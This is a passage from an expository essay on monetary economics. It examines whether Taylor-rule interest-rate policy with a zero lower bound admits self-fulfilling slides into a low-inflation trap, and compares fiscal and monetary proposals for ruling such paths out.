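| 5 | 1.49% | 3.24% | 1.24% |
| 6 | 1.24% | 2.86% | 0.86% |
| 7 | 0.86% | 2.29% | 0.29% |
| 8 | 0.29% | 1.44% | −0.56% |
| 9 | −0.56% | 0.16% | −1.84% |
| 10 | −1.84% | 0% | −2% |
| 11 and later | −2% | 0% | −2% |

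In every row, the central bank follows its rule, and the interest rate minus next year's inflation is 2%, as the Fisher equation requires. From year 10 onwards, the formula alone would give a negative rate, so the floor applies. Output and consumption never change, and every loan earns 2% in real terms, so no household would gain by saving more or less in any year. If the government adjusts its taxes as in Cochrane's example of ever-rising inflation, the transversality condition also holds, so the path is an equilibrium. Economists use the term *saddle connection* for a path that leaves the neighbourhood of one steady state and converges to another.

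Every other starting value below 2% also leads to inflation of −2%. The gap between inflation and the target grows by half each year until inflation falls below −0.67%, the level at which the interest rate reaches its floor. A year later, inflation is −2%. Inflation takes ten years to get there from 1.9%, fifteen from 1.99% and twenty-one from 1.999%, so starting ten times closer to the target adds only five or six years. Infinitely many paths start within any band around 2%, however narrow, and end at −2%.

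These paths do not contradict local determinacy. A test that allows only paths within half a point of the target accepts the first four values in the table and rejects the path at the fifth, 1.49%. The rejection is correct, because the path does not stay within half a point forever. But the forecast that people in the model make that year, 1.24% inflation, is also correct. If we widen the band to four points on either side, the path never leaves it, and the target is no longer the only equilibrium inside the band.

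The usual inference from local to global determinacy requires every path that leaves the neighbourhood of the target to explode, but here some stay bounded. With the zero bound in place, the example has two steady states and infinitely many bounded equilibrium paths, so local determinacy is the only one of the four uniqueness claims that still holds.

Woodford objected to paths of rising inflation because they require people to expect much more extreme inflation later. The objection is weaker for paths of falling inflation, because people never have to expect inflation more than four points from the target, whereas on rising paths there is no limit to what they must expect. Still, inflation of 1.9% this year requires people to expect deflation of 2% ten years from now, which is a big change.

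### How the floor keeps the path alive

In this example, the slide could not be an equilibrium without the floor. If the central bank applied its formula at all inflation rates, it would set a rate of −1.77% in year 10. No equilibrium in this model can include a negative rate, for the reason given earlier, so people could not correctly expect the path that leads to it. Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe describe the same contrast for models with separate periods in which money does not affect the marginal value of consumption. Self-fulfilling traps exist in those models if the rule keeps the rate at or above the floor, but not if the rule is active at all inflation rates.

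The example is a poor guide to the speed of the slide because its equations don't require a period to be a year. If each period lasts a month and all rates stay annualised, the sequence of numbers is the same, so inflation falls from 1.9% to −2% in ten months, or in ten days if each period lasts a day. The slide gets closer to a sudden drop as the periods get shorter, and it disappears in the limit of continuous time. This agrees with the earlier finding that inflation cannot move between the two steady states in the simplest continuous-time model.

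### The slide in continuous time

Benhabib and colleagues obtain a gradual slide in continuous time by assuming that money and consumption are complements. Prices are still flexible and consumption constant. As in the previous section, the marginal value of consumption must grow at the rate r minus the real interest rate. Under the rule, this growth rate is r + π − R(π).

Suppose inflation is between the two steady states. The rule then gives a lower nominal rate than r + π, so the marginal value of consumption has to be rising. Consumption is constant, so this requires growing money balances and therefore a falling nominal rate. The central bank lowers the nominal rate only when inflation falls. Inflation must therefore be falling. The whole chain amounts to one equation,

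change in inflation = k × (R(π) − r − π),

where k is positive and may vary with inflation.

With the exponential rule and the American averages from the previous section, the steady-state inflation rates are 4.2% and 0.7%. When inflation is 3%, the rule sets the interest rate at 4.4%, below the 4.8% that lenders require in the long run, so inflation falls. When inflation is 5% or 0%, the rule sets the interest rate above the long-run rate, so inflation rises, moving further from 4.2% in the first case and towards 0.7% in the second. Every path that starts between 0.7% and 4.2% ends at 0.7%, including those that start just below 4.2%. Benhabib and colleagues conclude that people's expectation of a slide is enough to cause one.

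This version depends on how money affects the value of consumption. If money and consumption were substitutes, k would be negative and inflation would return to the target from both sides, so the target would not be locally determinate, but the economy would not drift to the lower steady state either. If money had only a slight effect, inflation would have to fall very fast to bring about the required change. This is the realistic case, according to the calibrated and estimated models that Piergallini cites. A more believable account of the slide needs some other reason for inflation to move gradually.

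### Sticky prices

With sticky prices, such a path exists without the assumption about money. When money does not affect the marginal value of consumption, Benhabib and colleagues' sticky-price model has the same structure as Piergallini's two equations for output and inflation.

Output and inflation are both jump variables in this model. Expectations can start the economy at any point on a graph with output on the horizontal axis and inflation on the vertical axis, and the equations then determine the path that follows. A path is an equilibrium only if it can continue forever.

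Near a steady state, we can replace the curved equations with straight-line ones. Let *a* be the slope of the interest-rate rule at the steady state, and let κ measure how strongly output affects inflation. Then

growth rate of output = (a − 1) × inflation gap / σ

change in inflation = r × inflation gap − κ × output gap,

where both gaps are distances from the steady state. As before, two combinations of the variables each grow or shrink at their own rate. In continuous time, a positive rate means growth. The two rates add up to r, and their product is κ(a − 1)/σ.

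At the target, the rule is active, so *a* is above one and the product is positive. The sum is positive too, so both combinations grow. Every path that starts near the target therefore moves away from it, which is why the target is locally determinate. At the low-inflation steady state, *a* is below one and the product is negative, so one combination grows and the other shrinks. This makes the steady state a *saddle*. Most paths that approach it turn away again, but those that start on one curve, the *stable arm*, converge to it.

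In many economic models, a saddle implies a unique equilibrium path because the past fixes one of the variables, which determines a single starting point on the stable arm. Here the past fixes neither variable, so an equilibrium path to the trap can start at any point on the arm.

We can follow the stable arm backwards in time to see whether any of these paths start near the target. A steady state that repels every path attracts every path when time runs in reverse, and the stable arm spirals back into the target. Forwards in time, output and inflation start almost at their target values and swing around them in growing cycles, until one downswing carries inflation to the lower steady state.

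The swings arise because output and inflation affect each other. When inflation is above the target, the active rule raises the real interest rate above r. Output then grows, and the rising costs eventually bring inflation down, as in Piergallini's argument against ever-rising inflation. Once inflation is below the target, the real rate is below r, output shrinks, and in most swings inflation eventually starts rising again.

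*Monetary Policy and Global Equilibria in an Economy with Capital* (Hornstein, Hursey and Wolman, 2014), a preliminary paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, explains why the last swing is different. It first uses a sticky-price model without capital in which time moves in separate periods. To compute the connecting path, the researchers choose a point on the stable arm very close to the low-inflation steady state, where the straight-line approximation is accurate. They then solve the model's exact equations backwards from that point, one period at a time.

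The final stretch begins with inflation at the target and consumption above its target level and still rising. The rule therefore sets the usual nominal rate, but rising consumption requires a real rate above its usual level, so people must expect inflation to fall below the target. When it does, the central bank cuts the nominal rate by more than the fall in inflation. The real rate drops, and consumption starts to decline while inflation keeps falling. As inflation approaches the lower steady state, the central bank responds less strongly, and consumption and inflation level off.

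### The theorem and the calibration

Benhabib and colleagues proved a result of this kind in 1999, in the discussion-paper version of *The Perils of Taylor Rules*. Their Proposition 1 assumes that money has no effect on the marginal value of consumption and that households' intertemporal elasticity of substitution is at most one. Under these assumptions, if the real rate r and the excess of the rule's slope over one are both positive and sufficiently small, paths that start near the target converge either to the low-inflation steady state or to a *limit cycle*, a loop around the target that output and inflation repeat forever. The possible starting points form a curve in the first case, called a saddle connection, and fill an area in the second.

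The words "sufficiently small" limit the result considerably. When the slope is exactly one, the two steady states merge, and if r is also zero, both growth rates at the steady state are zero. The proof applies a 1975 theorem by Nancy Kopell and Louis Howard about small changes in the parameters of such a system, so it covers only economies in which the rule is barely active and the two steady states lie close together. The proof gives no figure for how far the slope can rise above one, so it does not show whether the result holds at Taylor's slope of 1.5.

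Benhabib and colleagues use simulation for realistic parameter values. They use the American averages for inflation and interest rates, with a slope of 1.5 at the target, and take their other parameters from standard sources. The intertemporal elasticity is one half, firms charge 5% more than their marginal cost, and the cost of changing prices is set from a separate estimate of price stickiness. In the resulting diagram, the stable arm of the low-inflation steady state winds back into the target. Inflation along the connecting path stays between 0.7% and 5.7%, a range that would not be unusual in American data.

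They then change one feature at a time:

- They raise the slope of the rule at the target from 1.5 to 2.
- They lower the inflation target from 4.2% to 3%.
- They divide the cost of changing prices by ten, which makes the economy move along the path much faster.
- They raise the annual velocity of money from 3 to 20, to represent an economy that needs little money for its purchases.
- They raise the rate at which households discount the future from 1.8% to 4%.
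- They raise the markup over marginal cost from 5% to 20%.

The connection remains after each change, which is evidence that it does not depend on one special choice of parameters, although six diagrams cannot cover every combination. The first change is especially relevant to policy because it shows that a more aggressive response to inflation does not break the connection.

The results are more varied when money does affect the marginal value of consumption. A second proposition by Benhabib and colleagues, again for parameters close to a special point, allows for paths that return to the target, as well as limit cycles and saddle connections. When money and consumption are complements, their simulations look much like the earlier ones. When the two are substitutes, changing the parameters sometimes removes the saddle connection, but the target then usually begins to attract nearby paths,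 so even local determinacy is lost.

### A connection without cycles

Piergallini's paper of October 2026 closes most of the gap between the 1999 theorem and its simulations. He assumes that the rule is a smooth convex curve that stays above zero and is active at the target, and that the second steady state exists. Under these assumptions, limit cycles are impossible in his cashless economy, and a saddle connection exists for all parameter values. The result doesn't require the slope at the target to be close to one or the real rate to be close to zero.

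The argument against cycles uses areas on a graph of inflation against the logarithm of the marginal value of consumption, which falls as output rises. Piergallini shows that when every point in a patch of this graph moves as the equations require, the patch's area grows at the constant rate r, wherever the patch lies and whatever its shape. If a path formed a closed loop, the points inside would stay inside, because paths cannot cross, and the area they cover would never change. This contradicts growth at the rate r, so no closed loop exists.

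The same calculation works for the 1999 equations when money does not affect the marginal value of consumption, because areas also grow at the constant rate r under those equations. The saddle connection is therefore the only one of the two outcomes in Proposition 1 that can occur. When money does affect the marginal value of consumption, areas grow at different rates in different places, and the argument no longer applies.

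Piergallini next shows that a path that does not start at the target can do only one of two things. It can converge to the low-inflation steady state along the stable arm, or its inflation can eventually fall below that steady state and keep falling. In the second case, the nominal rate has almost no room left to fall, so the real rate rises without limit. Households then want their consumption to grow ever faster, and output reaches its maximum within a finite time. The path cannot continue beyond that point, so it is not an equilibrium. The only equilibria are therefore the target itself and the continuum of paths on the stable arm.

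He can then show that the stable arm reaches the target's neighbourhood, using a small circle around the target. If none of the circle's points lay on the stable arm, then by the previous step they would all end up in the region below the low-inflation steady state. Neighbouring points move almost together, so the circle would stretch and bend on the way but never break. Once all its points had arrived, it would be a closed curve lying entirely in that region.

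As the points on the circle move along their paths, none can pass through the target, because the only path through the target is the one that stays there. The curve they form must therefore still surround the target, like a loop of string around a nail. But a curve that lies entirely below the target cannot surround it, so at least one point on the circle must be on the stable arm after all. Since the circle can be as small as we like, paths to the trap start arbitrarily close to the target.

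Both arguments rely on two variables describing the whole private economy, which is why Piergallini leaves open whether the result carries over to Calvo pricing. Under Calvo pricing, some firms are stuck with old prices, so the spread of prices across firms depends on past inflation and becomes a third variable. In three dimensions a loop no longer encloses a point, and paths can behave in ways that are impossible in two. Benhabib and colleagues conjectured in 1999 that a version of Calvo's model with optimising firms would have the same global multiplicity, since its price-setting equation looks similar.

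Adding capital, meaning machines and buildings, adds a variable that cannot jump. In simulations of this case by Hornstein and colleagues, the target is still locally determinate when the rule responds to current inflation, and one path links it to the low-inflation steady state, with swings that first grow and then fade. They also find many equilibrium paths that start with the target's capital stock and end at the lower steady state, including one on which inflation also starts at its target. These paths do not start near the target in every respect, but the central bank could not prevent them by ensuring that capital started at the target's level. If the rule responds to expected future inflation instead, neither steady state is locally determinate. The simulations are examples and not a proof, but they suggest that the connection between the two steady states does not depend on leaving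 capital out.

### Why the slide can look like ordinary fluctuation

Benhabib and colleagues warn that an econometrician with data from a saddle connection might conclude that inflation was fluctuating stably around the target. The standard example shows part of the reason. In the first nine years of the table, inflation and the interest rate fit the formula exactly, so anyone who plotted them would correctly estimate a slope of 1.5. But it would be a mistake to infer from this that inflation was anchored at the target, since people in those years already expect deflation. On the target path, inflation never varies, so the slope can't be estimated from the data.

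In the sticky-price model, inflation repeatedly rises above the target and drops below it instead of falling steadily. With the American calibration, monetary policy is active whenever inflation is above 2.6%. Piergallini describes paths that start on the connection near the target as initially indistinguishable from the intended equilibrium.

When paths spiral, the swings grow at half of r, because the two growth rates at the target have the same real part and add up to r. With the calibration of Benhabib and colleagues, that is 0.9% a year. Their other parameters imply that a small swing lasts about six and a half years, so each swing is only about 6% larger than the last. A swing of a tenth of a point would take roughly 250 years to grow to one point. Random shocks of ordinary size would hide this trend in a few decades of data.

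These numbers make the warning about data more convincing, but they make the connection a weaker account of how an economy would fall into a trap. If inflation starts very close to the target, the calibrated model takes centuries to reach the lower steady state. To get there within a few years, the economy must start on one of the outer turns of the spiral, where inflation is already well away from the target at times. A path that starts there is also an equilibrium, because both variables can jump. A higher real rate makes the swings grow only moderately faster. In Piergallini's numerical illustration, where the real rate is 4% a year, small swings double in size about every 35 years.

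Some paths leave the target without spiraling around it. This happens if the rule is only just active or if output has very little effect on inflation. Even then, both growth rates are positive and add up to r, so neither can exceed r. The standard example, in which the gap grows by half every year, greatly exaggerates how fast an active rule pushes other paths away from the target when prices are sticky.

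Local determinacy can therefore depend on a small term. In Guillermo Calvo's original 1983 model, where firms set prices by a rule of thumb, the r × inflation gap term is missing, so the change in inflation depends only on demand and the growth rates add up to zero. Benhabib and colleagues note that a continuum of cycles surrounds the target there, each repeating forever. Some of them stay arbitrarily close to the target, so the target is not even the only equilibrium nearby.

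Benhabib and colleagues also conclude that central banks with an active policy near their target are more likely to lead the economy into deflation than central banks with a passive policy everywhere. Their results show that paths into the trap are equilibria, but the target path is also an equilibrium and the model assigns no probability to either, so the results do not support a claim about likelihood.

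## Policies and assumptions that leave only one path

Economists have two ways to rule out the paths that lead to the low-inflation steady state. They can look for a policy that gives people on such a path a reason to behave differently, so that the path is no longer an equilibrium. Or they can assume that nobody expects such a path and prove that only one of the remaining paths is an equilibrium. A central bank or government can adopt a policy, but it cannot make people's expectations satisfy an assumption. Most proposals need both a policy and an assumption, so it matters which paths each proof considers.

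### Debt that households would not want to hold

In the standard example, the slide to −2% inflation is an equilibrium only if it satisfies the transversality condition, and whether it does depends on the government's budget. In *Avoiding Liquidity Traps*, Benhabib, Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe (2000) proposed several fiscal and monetary policies that rule out the trap while keeping the target locally determinate. Under their fiscal proposal, the government commits to loosening the budget so much at low inflation that the trap violates the transversality condition.

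Suppose, for example, that the government always owes $100 and collects just enough in taxes to pay the interest. At the target, the interest rate is 4%, so the discounted value of $100 owed at a future date shrinks towards zero as that date gets further away, and the transversality condition holds. At −2% inflation, the interest rate is zero, so the government collects nothing. Its debt is still $100, but falling prices raise the debt's purchasing power by about 2% a year. The real interest rate is also about 2%, so the discounted value of the debt never shrinks and the transversality condition fails.

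Households in the trap would therefore own wealth they never spend, and each could do better by selling a bond and buying goods. Output is fixed, so if all of them tried this, demand would exceed supply. This budget rule removes every falling path in the standard example, because they all end at −2%.

With the exponential interest-rate rule, the interest rate is 2.5% at the second steady state (the trap) and 6% at the target. The government's nominal debt would therefore have to grow by at least 2.5% a year to exclude the trap, but by less than 6% so that the target remains an equilibrium.

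The budget rule does not remove paths of ever-rising inflation, because interest rates on those paths are even higher than at the target and the discounted value of the debt falls to zero. So in the standard example, the target is unique only among paths on which inflation stays bounded. In Piergallini's sticky-price economy, where the limit on output excludes ever-rising inflation, a suitable rule of this kind would leave the target as the only equilibrium.

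### The objection that this is a threat

Cochrane called policies of this kind a "threat to blow up the economy". They make deflation inconsistent with households' best choices, so no equilibrium with deflation exists, but they do not describe how the economy would get back to the target if people came to expect deflation. He also doubted that the government could use such a threat against households. A threat normally works on someone who can avoid the punishment by behaving differently, but a single household is too small to affect inflation.

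Defenders of the policy can answer that the government would not have to do anything destructive. If prices fell, it would collect less in taxes than it needed to back its debt, and households would feel richer and spend more. Many economists would recommend a tax cut in a slump for the same reason. This makes the policy more plausible, but it doesn't determine which prices and quantities would result if prices had already begun to fall.

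Another reply is to specify what happens after every possible choice, including those that nobody makes in equilibrium. Marco Bassetto did this for fiscal policy in 2002 by modelling the government and households as players in a game. However, Angeletos, Lian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monetary-Fiscal Interactions* that he studied an economy with flexible prices.

Piergallini avoids the switch altogether. He looks for a monetary and fiscal policy that never changes and still leaves only one equilibrium.

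### Why a small response to debt is too much

Let the government's budget surplus, before interest, be

surplus = s + α × debt,

where *s* does not depend on the debt and α is the response of the surplus to it, both in real terms. Economists usually compare α with the real interest rate. If α is larger, the government stabilises its debt by itself. If α is smaller, a debt that starts too high keeps growing unless inflation or lower real interest rates reduce it.

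For the transversality condition, Piergallini shows that the important question is whether α is zero. Debt grows at the real interest rate, less the surplus. The discounted value of debt shrinks at the same real rate, so the two effects cancel:

change in discounted debt = −α × discounted debt − discounted value of s.

If the real rate is 2% and α is only 0.1% a year, an excess of debt over its steady-state level grows by 1.9% a year, but its discounted value falls by 0.1% a year. That value takes about 700 years to halve, but it approaches zero, which is all the transversality condition requires. The same holds for any positive α, provided that the discounted value of *s* also approaches zero, as it does when inflation converges to either steady state.

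This is why the usual fiscal policy, with α above the real rate, does not exclude the trap. It also creates a problem for a policy economists had considered safe, which combines a passive interest-rate rule with an α that is positive but smaller than the real rate. A rule that is passive at every inflation rate has only one steady state, the target. In the sticky-price economy, many paths of output and inflation converge to it, and the usual eigenvalue test selects the one on which government debt also stays bounded.

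Households' optimal choices don't require debt to stay bounded. On the other paths, debt eventually grows at the real interest rate minus α, or becomes negative and falls without limit, while output and inflation return to normal. Households can pay the rising taxes out of the rising interest they receive. Piergallini concludes that all these paths are equilibria, even though the target is locally determinate by the usual test.

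Cochrane excludes these paths by also requiring a stable ratio of debt to national income, which he describes as going "beyond the transversality condition". The requirement is reasonable, since few people would expect a government's debt to grow to a thousand times national income without a crisis. But it is an assumption about which paths people consider possible, and the fiscal rule does not enforce it.

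### Surpluses that do not depend on debt

If α is exactly zero, the discounted value of debt no longer shrinks by itself. In the distant future it equals today's debt minus the present value of all future surpluses. The transversality condition therefore requires

today's debt = present value of future surpluses.

In the sticky-price economy, the price level cannot jump, so today's real debt is given. The present value of surpluses can still change because it depends on future real interest rates, which depend on inflation. Under a passive rule, higher starting inflation lowers real interest rates in every later year, which makes the same surpluses worth more today. Because the present value always rises with starting inflation, at most one starting inflation rate can make it equal the debt.

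For example, let the rule have a slope of 0.8 and the normal real rate be 2%, and suppose that the gap between inflation and its target closes at a rate of 25% a year. If the government owes 1% more than its surpluses would be worth at the normal real rate, inflation must start about 1.35 points above the target. The real rate is then 0.27 points lower at first and gradually returns to normal, which raises the present value by the missing 1%. (This uses the straight-line approximation near the target.)

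Piergallini then excludes the other paths one group at a time:

- If inflation starts too low but still returns to the target, government debt exceeds the value of the surpluses. Households accumulate wealth that they never spend, which is not optimal.
- If inflation starts too high and returns to the target, the surpluses are worth more than the debt. Households end up borrowing from the government to pay their taxes and roll over the loans forever, which their borrowing limit forbids.
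- If inflation rises without limit, a passive rule makes the real rate fall without limit, so the present value of the taxes that households owe is infinite. They could pay only by borrowing forever.
- If inflation falls without limit, the path ends when output reaches its maximum, as it does under an active rule.

This leaves one equilibrium among all perfect-foresight paths in the model, without the need to assume a bound on inflation or debt. An equilibrium exists only if today's debt is not too large. In the numerical illustration, no starting inflation rate can support a debt of more than about one and a half times its steady-state level. The proof also assumes that *s* stays above some positive minimum.

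The interest-rate rule in this proof is passive everywhere, so the result does not support the Taylor principle. Under an active rule with a floor, surpluses that are independent of debt would not distinguish between the two steady states, because the real rate, and therefore the debt that a constant surplus can support, is the same at both.

It is also uncertain whether actual governments meet the condition. Henning Bohn found in 1998 that American surpluses tend to rise with the debt, which suggests a positive α. Cochrane replies that the data cannot settle this. A government might raise its surpluses to repay its debt at the price level it was aiming for, but refuse to raise them further when unexpectedly low inflation increases the debt's real value. Its surpluses would still rise with its debt in equilibrium, although they would not respond to the changes in real value that matter for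 uniqueness.

Piergallini's policy involves no sudden switch, which answers part of Cochrane's objection to threats. But people must still believe that the government would leave its surpluses unchanged on paths where its debt grew without limit. They never see it do so, because those paths do not occur.

### The dispute over fiscal policy

Angeletos and colleagues deny that a fiscal rule can remove the other equilibria. In their model, firms always produce whatever people want to buy, so one household's spending is another household's income. If the central bank holds the real interest rate at the rate at which households discount the future, each household spends the average income it expects over its lifetime. A household therefore earns and spends 100 baskets of goods a year if everybody else spends 100 a year forever, and 101 if everybody else spends 101.

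Any constant level of spending is therefore self-fulfilling. Angeletos and colleagues prove that a continuum of equilibria also exists under more general interest-rate rules that eventually fix the real rate, and under a Taylor-type rule, active or passive, that the central bank follows forever. They place no upper limit on output, so some of their equilibria would be impossible in Piergallini's economy. But the equilibria with constant spending do not rely on unlimited output.

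Suppose the economy also has a government that owes 102 baskets and taxes 2% of all income each year, starting this year. At a real rate of 2% and an income of 100, those taxes are worth exactly 102 baskets today. The government then gives households another 1.02 baskets' worth of bonds and promises never to change the tax rate. The taxes cover the larger debt only if income rises permanently to 101.

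Supporters of the *fiscal theory of the price level*, in which the value of government debt determines inflation, would conclude that income must rise to 101. If it stayed at 100, households would own bonds worth more than the taxes they expected to pay, and they would want to spend the difference. An income of 101 is the only one at which every household makes its best choice and the government keeps its promise. This is a *competitive equilibrium*, in which households take prices, incomes and taxes as given. Angeletos and colleagues agree that, under this definition, a suitable fiscal rule can leave exactly one equilibrium.

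They prefer to treat the economy as a game in which households understand how its parts fit together. A household that expects everyone else to spend 100 knows that a 2% tax cannot cover the debt. It concludes that the government will have to raise taxes or default, and that the extra bonds do not make households richer as a group. So it also spends 100. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that each household's plan is best given everyone else's, and spending is 100 because the households do not believe the government's promise. The fiscal rule does not change the set of Nash equilibria.

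The disagreement is about what people expect the government to do when its tax plan would not balance its budget. Fiscal theorists assume it keeps to the plan, so households that expect lower spending find themselves with too much wealth. Angeletos and colleagues assume households expect the budget to balance somehow, however much people spend. When they add default to the model, any fiscal rule allows a continuum of equilibria, in which lower spending goes with larger losses for bondholders.

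Piergallini's analysis gives the fiscal theorists some support. A government whose debt grows at the market interest rate can keep borrowing as long as households are willing to lend, so it is never forced to raise taxes. Households would eventually prefer to spend instead, but only if they still expect unchanged taxes when the debt is a hundred times its original size. Data from an economy in equilibrium will not show which belief is right, for much the same reason that data from the target path do not reveal the slope of the interest-rate rule.

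### Restricting beliefs about the distant future

Angeletos and colleagues restore uniqueness by assuming people expect that, from some date onwards, output and the real interest rate will be at the levels they would have if prices were flexible. The date can be as distant as we like, but it must be finite.

Suppose normal spending is 100, the real rate is 2%, and the date is 200 years away. Income after that date makes up about 1.9% of the present value of a household's lifetime income. If everyone else spends 101 until then and 100 afterwards, a household's average income is about 100.98, so it spends slightly less than the others. The same is true for any level above 100, and below 100 a household spends slightly more than the others. Only 100 is self-fulfilling, so a boom in this model cannot begin unless it would last forever.

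Assuming that the economy approaches normal output gradually does not guarantee a single path, because under a passive rule many paths do so, and they differ in every year. Angeletos and colleagues instead assume that the economy reaches normal output by a finite date. They prove that the equilibrium is then unique under both passive and active rules, and that fiscal policy has no effect on output or inflation. They also consider households that value their savings as a safety buffer, so that government debt affects their spending. That model also has a continuum of equilibria until they impose the finite date.

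They defend the assumption by arguing that new-Keynesian models are meant to explain short-run fluctuations, and that economists cannot easily test what people believe about the very distant future. These are good reasons for a modeller to adopt it. But the assumption excludes a permanent liquidity trap by definition, so it cannot help a central bank learn how to prevent one.

Their uniqueness proofs also leave out the floor on interest rates. This matters, for example, in an economy with an inflation target of zero and a normal real rate of 2%, where everyone knows that output will be normal from next year onwards. Each 1% shortfall in output this year lowers inflation over the coming year by 2 points, and households cut this year's spending by 1% for each point by which the real rate exceeds 2%. The central bank sets its interest rate at 2 + 1.5 × inflation, with a floor at zero.

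Normal output this year is an equilibrium. Now suppose people expect output to be 2% below normal. Inflation is then −4%, the formula gives an interest rate of −4%, and the central bank sets the rate at zero. The real rate is 4%, two points above normal, so spending is 2% below normal, as expected. Both paths reach normal output next year. The second path disappears if a 1% shortfall in output reduces inflation by less than 1 point, so uniqueness in this example depends on how strongly prices respond to output.

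### When a known end point is enough

In a 2023 article, Tom Holden studied models that are linear apart from a floor, assuming that the economy eventually returns to a given steady state. He found a necessary and sufficient condition for exactly one path to lead back there, whatever temporary disturbances occur.

His method treats the floor as a series of upward adjustments to the interest rate that people know about in advance. Each adjustment affects output and inflation, so it also changes the rate that the central bank's formula gives. The effects of every adjustment on the interest rate in every period form a matrix. Exactly one path exists for every disturbance if and only if this is a *P-matrix*, which means that every submatrix made by keeping the same-numbered rows and columns has a positive determinant.

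When the floor can bind in only one period, the matrix has a single entry, and the condition is that an upward adjustment must raise the interest rate. In the example above, an upward adjustment lowers it. A one-point adjustment reduces output by 0.5% and inflation by 1 point. The formula then lowers the rate by 1.5 points, so the rate ends up half a point lower. An adjustment of 4 points therefore takes the rate from 2% to zero, which gives the second path.

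Holden finds that the condition fails in widely used new-Keynesian models, even when the rule is active and everyone believes inflation will eventually return to the target. It holds under *price-level targeting*, where the central bank responds to the gap between the price level and its planned path. If prices fall behind that path, the central bank has to let them catch up. People expect the catch-up, so they are less inclined to postpone spending.

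Suppose the central bank in the example sets its rate at 2% plus 1.5 points for each percent by which it expects next year's prices to exceed their planned level. A one-point upward adjustment then raises the rate by about 0.1 points instead of lowering it by half a point, so the second path no longer exists.

The assumption about the end point is still essential. Suppose that in the standard example the planned price level rises by 2% a year. If people expect prices to fall by 2% a year forever, the price level drops further and further below the plan, and the formula gives an ever more negative rate. The central bank can only keep its rate at zero, which is the rate lenders require. Permanent deflation therefore remains an equilibrium, and Holden excludes it by assuming that people expect inflation to be positive eventually.

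### When no equilibrium exists

A floor can also leave an economy without any bounded equilibrium. In the standard example, the real rate that lenders require falls to −3% this year and returns to 2% next year. The nominal rate cannot be negative, so people must expect inflation of at least 3% next year. But the usual formula applies again by then, and inflation that starts that high keeps rising, so no path returns to the target or leads to the trap.

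If the real rate falls only to −1%, there are many bounded equilibria. Inflation can be 0% this year, with an interest rate of 1%, and return to the target next year. Or people can expect inflation of 1.5% next year, which starts a slide in inflation to −2%.

In 2022, Guido Ascari and Sophocles Mavroeidis showed that a large class of models with a floor do not generally have an equilibrium unless economists restrict the parameters or the size of the shocks. Restricting the shocks usually leaves a very large number of equilibria. A proof that assumes small shocks may therefore establish that an equilibrium exists without helping to show that it is the only one.

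Price-level targeting solves the existence problem in the example with the larger shock. Suppose the central bank sets its rate at 4% plus 1.5 points for each percent by which prices exceed their planned level. This year's inflation is 0%, so prices are 2% below plan and the formula gives a rate of 1%. Prices catch up next year with 4% inflation, and lenders accept the 1% rate because it gives them the required real return of −3%. This is the only path that returns prices to their planned level.

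A promise about future interest rates can do the same. Suppose the central bank keeps its formula for responding to inflation, but promises that whenever the floor holds its rate above the formula, it will subtract the difference from the formula the following year. In the example, inflation is about −1.67% this year and the formula gives −1.5%, so the bank must subtract 1.5 points next year. Inflation is then 3%, and the bank sets a rate of 4% instead of 5.5%, which allows inflation to return to 2% the year after.

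When prices are sticky, such a promise typically means keeping the rate at zero for longer than current conditions require. Lee and Nomura (2026), in *The Spender of Last Resort*, trace the reasoning to Gauti Eggertsson and Michael Woodford, who argued in 2003 that monetary policy at the floor has little effect unless it changes what people expect. But promising to stay at zero longer cannot remove the permanent trap, because people in it already expect the rate to stay at zero forever.

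### Public spending at the floor

Lee and Nomura use the government's budget to rule out the other paths. In their model, the government buys additional goods only when the interest rate is at its floor of zero, and pays for them with taxes in the same period. It buys just enough to raise output and inflation to the point where the central bank's formula no longer gives a negative rate.

With parameters chosen to resemble the US economy, the floor binds about 5% of the time. The extra purchases average 2.65% of output when the policy is active and 0.14% over the whole simulation. This policy works through the demand for goods, unlike the fiscal switch, which works through the amount of debt households hold.

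Lee and Nomura call the result global determinacy, but they define the term as uniqueness among bounded *recursive equilibria*. In a recursive equilibrium, output, inflation and the other variables depend only on the current state, which here means last period's interest rate and the current shocks. Two economies in the same state must therefore behave identically, even if people in one have started to expect deflation only because everyone else does. The definition thus excludes many self-fulfilling paths regardless of the spending policy.

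Their proof also leaves open whether the equilibrium is unique in that class, because more than one set of functions linking the state of the economy to output and inflation might satisfy the equilibrium conditions. The proof takes one set as given and shows that interest rates then have a single long-run distribution, meaning that each rate occurs with a definite frequency over a long enough time.

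The spending rule prevents the formula from giving a negative interest rate, but it does not ensure that inflation returns to the target. The equations appear to allow a second steady state, in which the interest rate stays at zero, prices keep falling, and the government spends heavily forever. With Lee and Nomura's parameters, the additional purchases would be about a third of normal output, by a rough calculation. A limit on public spending might rule out this steady state, but the proof does not include one.

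### What each proposal leaves unique

The table separates what policy does from what economists assume, and gives the class of paths within which each proposal leaves a single equilibrium.

| Proposal | What policy does | What economists assume | Class of paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal switch, as in Benhabib and colleagues | Makes debt too large for households to hold in the trap | The government would carry out the policy | Paths with bounded inflation in the standard example; all paths if limited output excludes ever-rising inflation |
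| Passive interest-rate rule and a small positive response of surpluses to debt | Leaves one path with bounded debt near the target | Debt stays bounded | Paths near the target with bounded debt |
| Passive interest-rate rule and surpluses independent of debt, as in Piergallini | Allows only one starting inflation rate to match the debt | Surpluses never respond to debt, and debt is not too large | All perfect-foresight competitive equilibria in the model |
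| Normal output from a finite date, as in Angeletos and colleagues | Nothing | People expect normal output from that date | Paths with normal output from that date, without a floor on rates |
| Price-level targeting, as in Holden | Makes prices catch up after a shortfall | Inflation is eventually positive | Perfect-foresight paths that return to the target steady state |
| Promise to make up for the floor | Keeps later rates lower than usual | Inflation returns to the target | Paths that return to the target, in the standard example |
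| Spending at the floor, as in Lee and Nomura | Supports demand when the rate is zero | Equilibria are bounded and recursive | Bounded recursive equilibria by their definition; the proof shows only one long-run distribution for each equilibrium |

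## Learning rules and Japan's experience as tests of the second steady state

Under rational expectations, economists can work out which forecasts would come true, but not how people would come to hold them. Many have therefore asked where the economy would end up if people started with a mistaken forecast and revised it as they saw the results. If it always ended up at the target, a central bank could perhaps ignore the second steady state. Japan allows a more direct test, because it spent many years with near-zero interest rates and slowly falling prices.

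### Learning in the standard example

Suppose everyone in the standard example expects inflation of *e* percent from next year on. Lenders then require a nominal rate of 2 + e, and the central bank sets that rate at only one level of current inflation. As long as *e* is above −2%, that level is

inflation this year = 2 + (e − 2) / 1.5.

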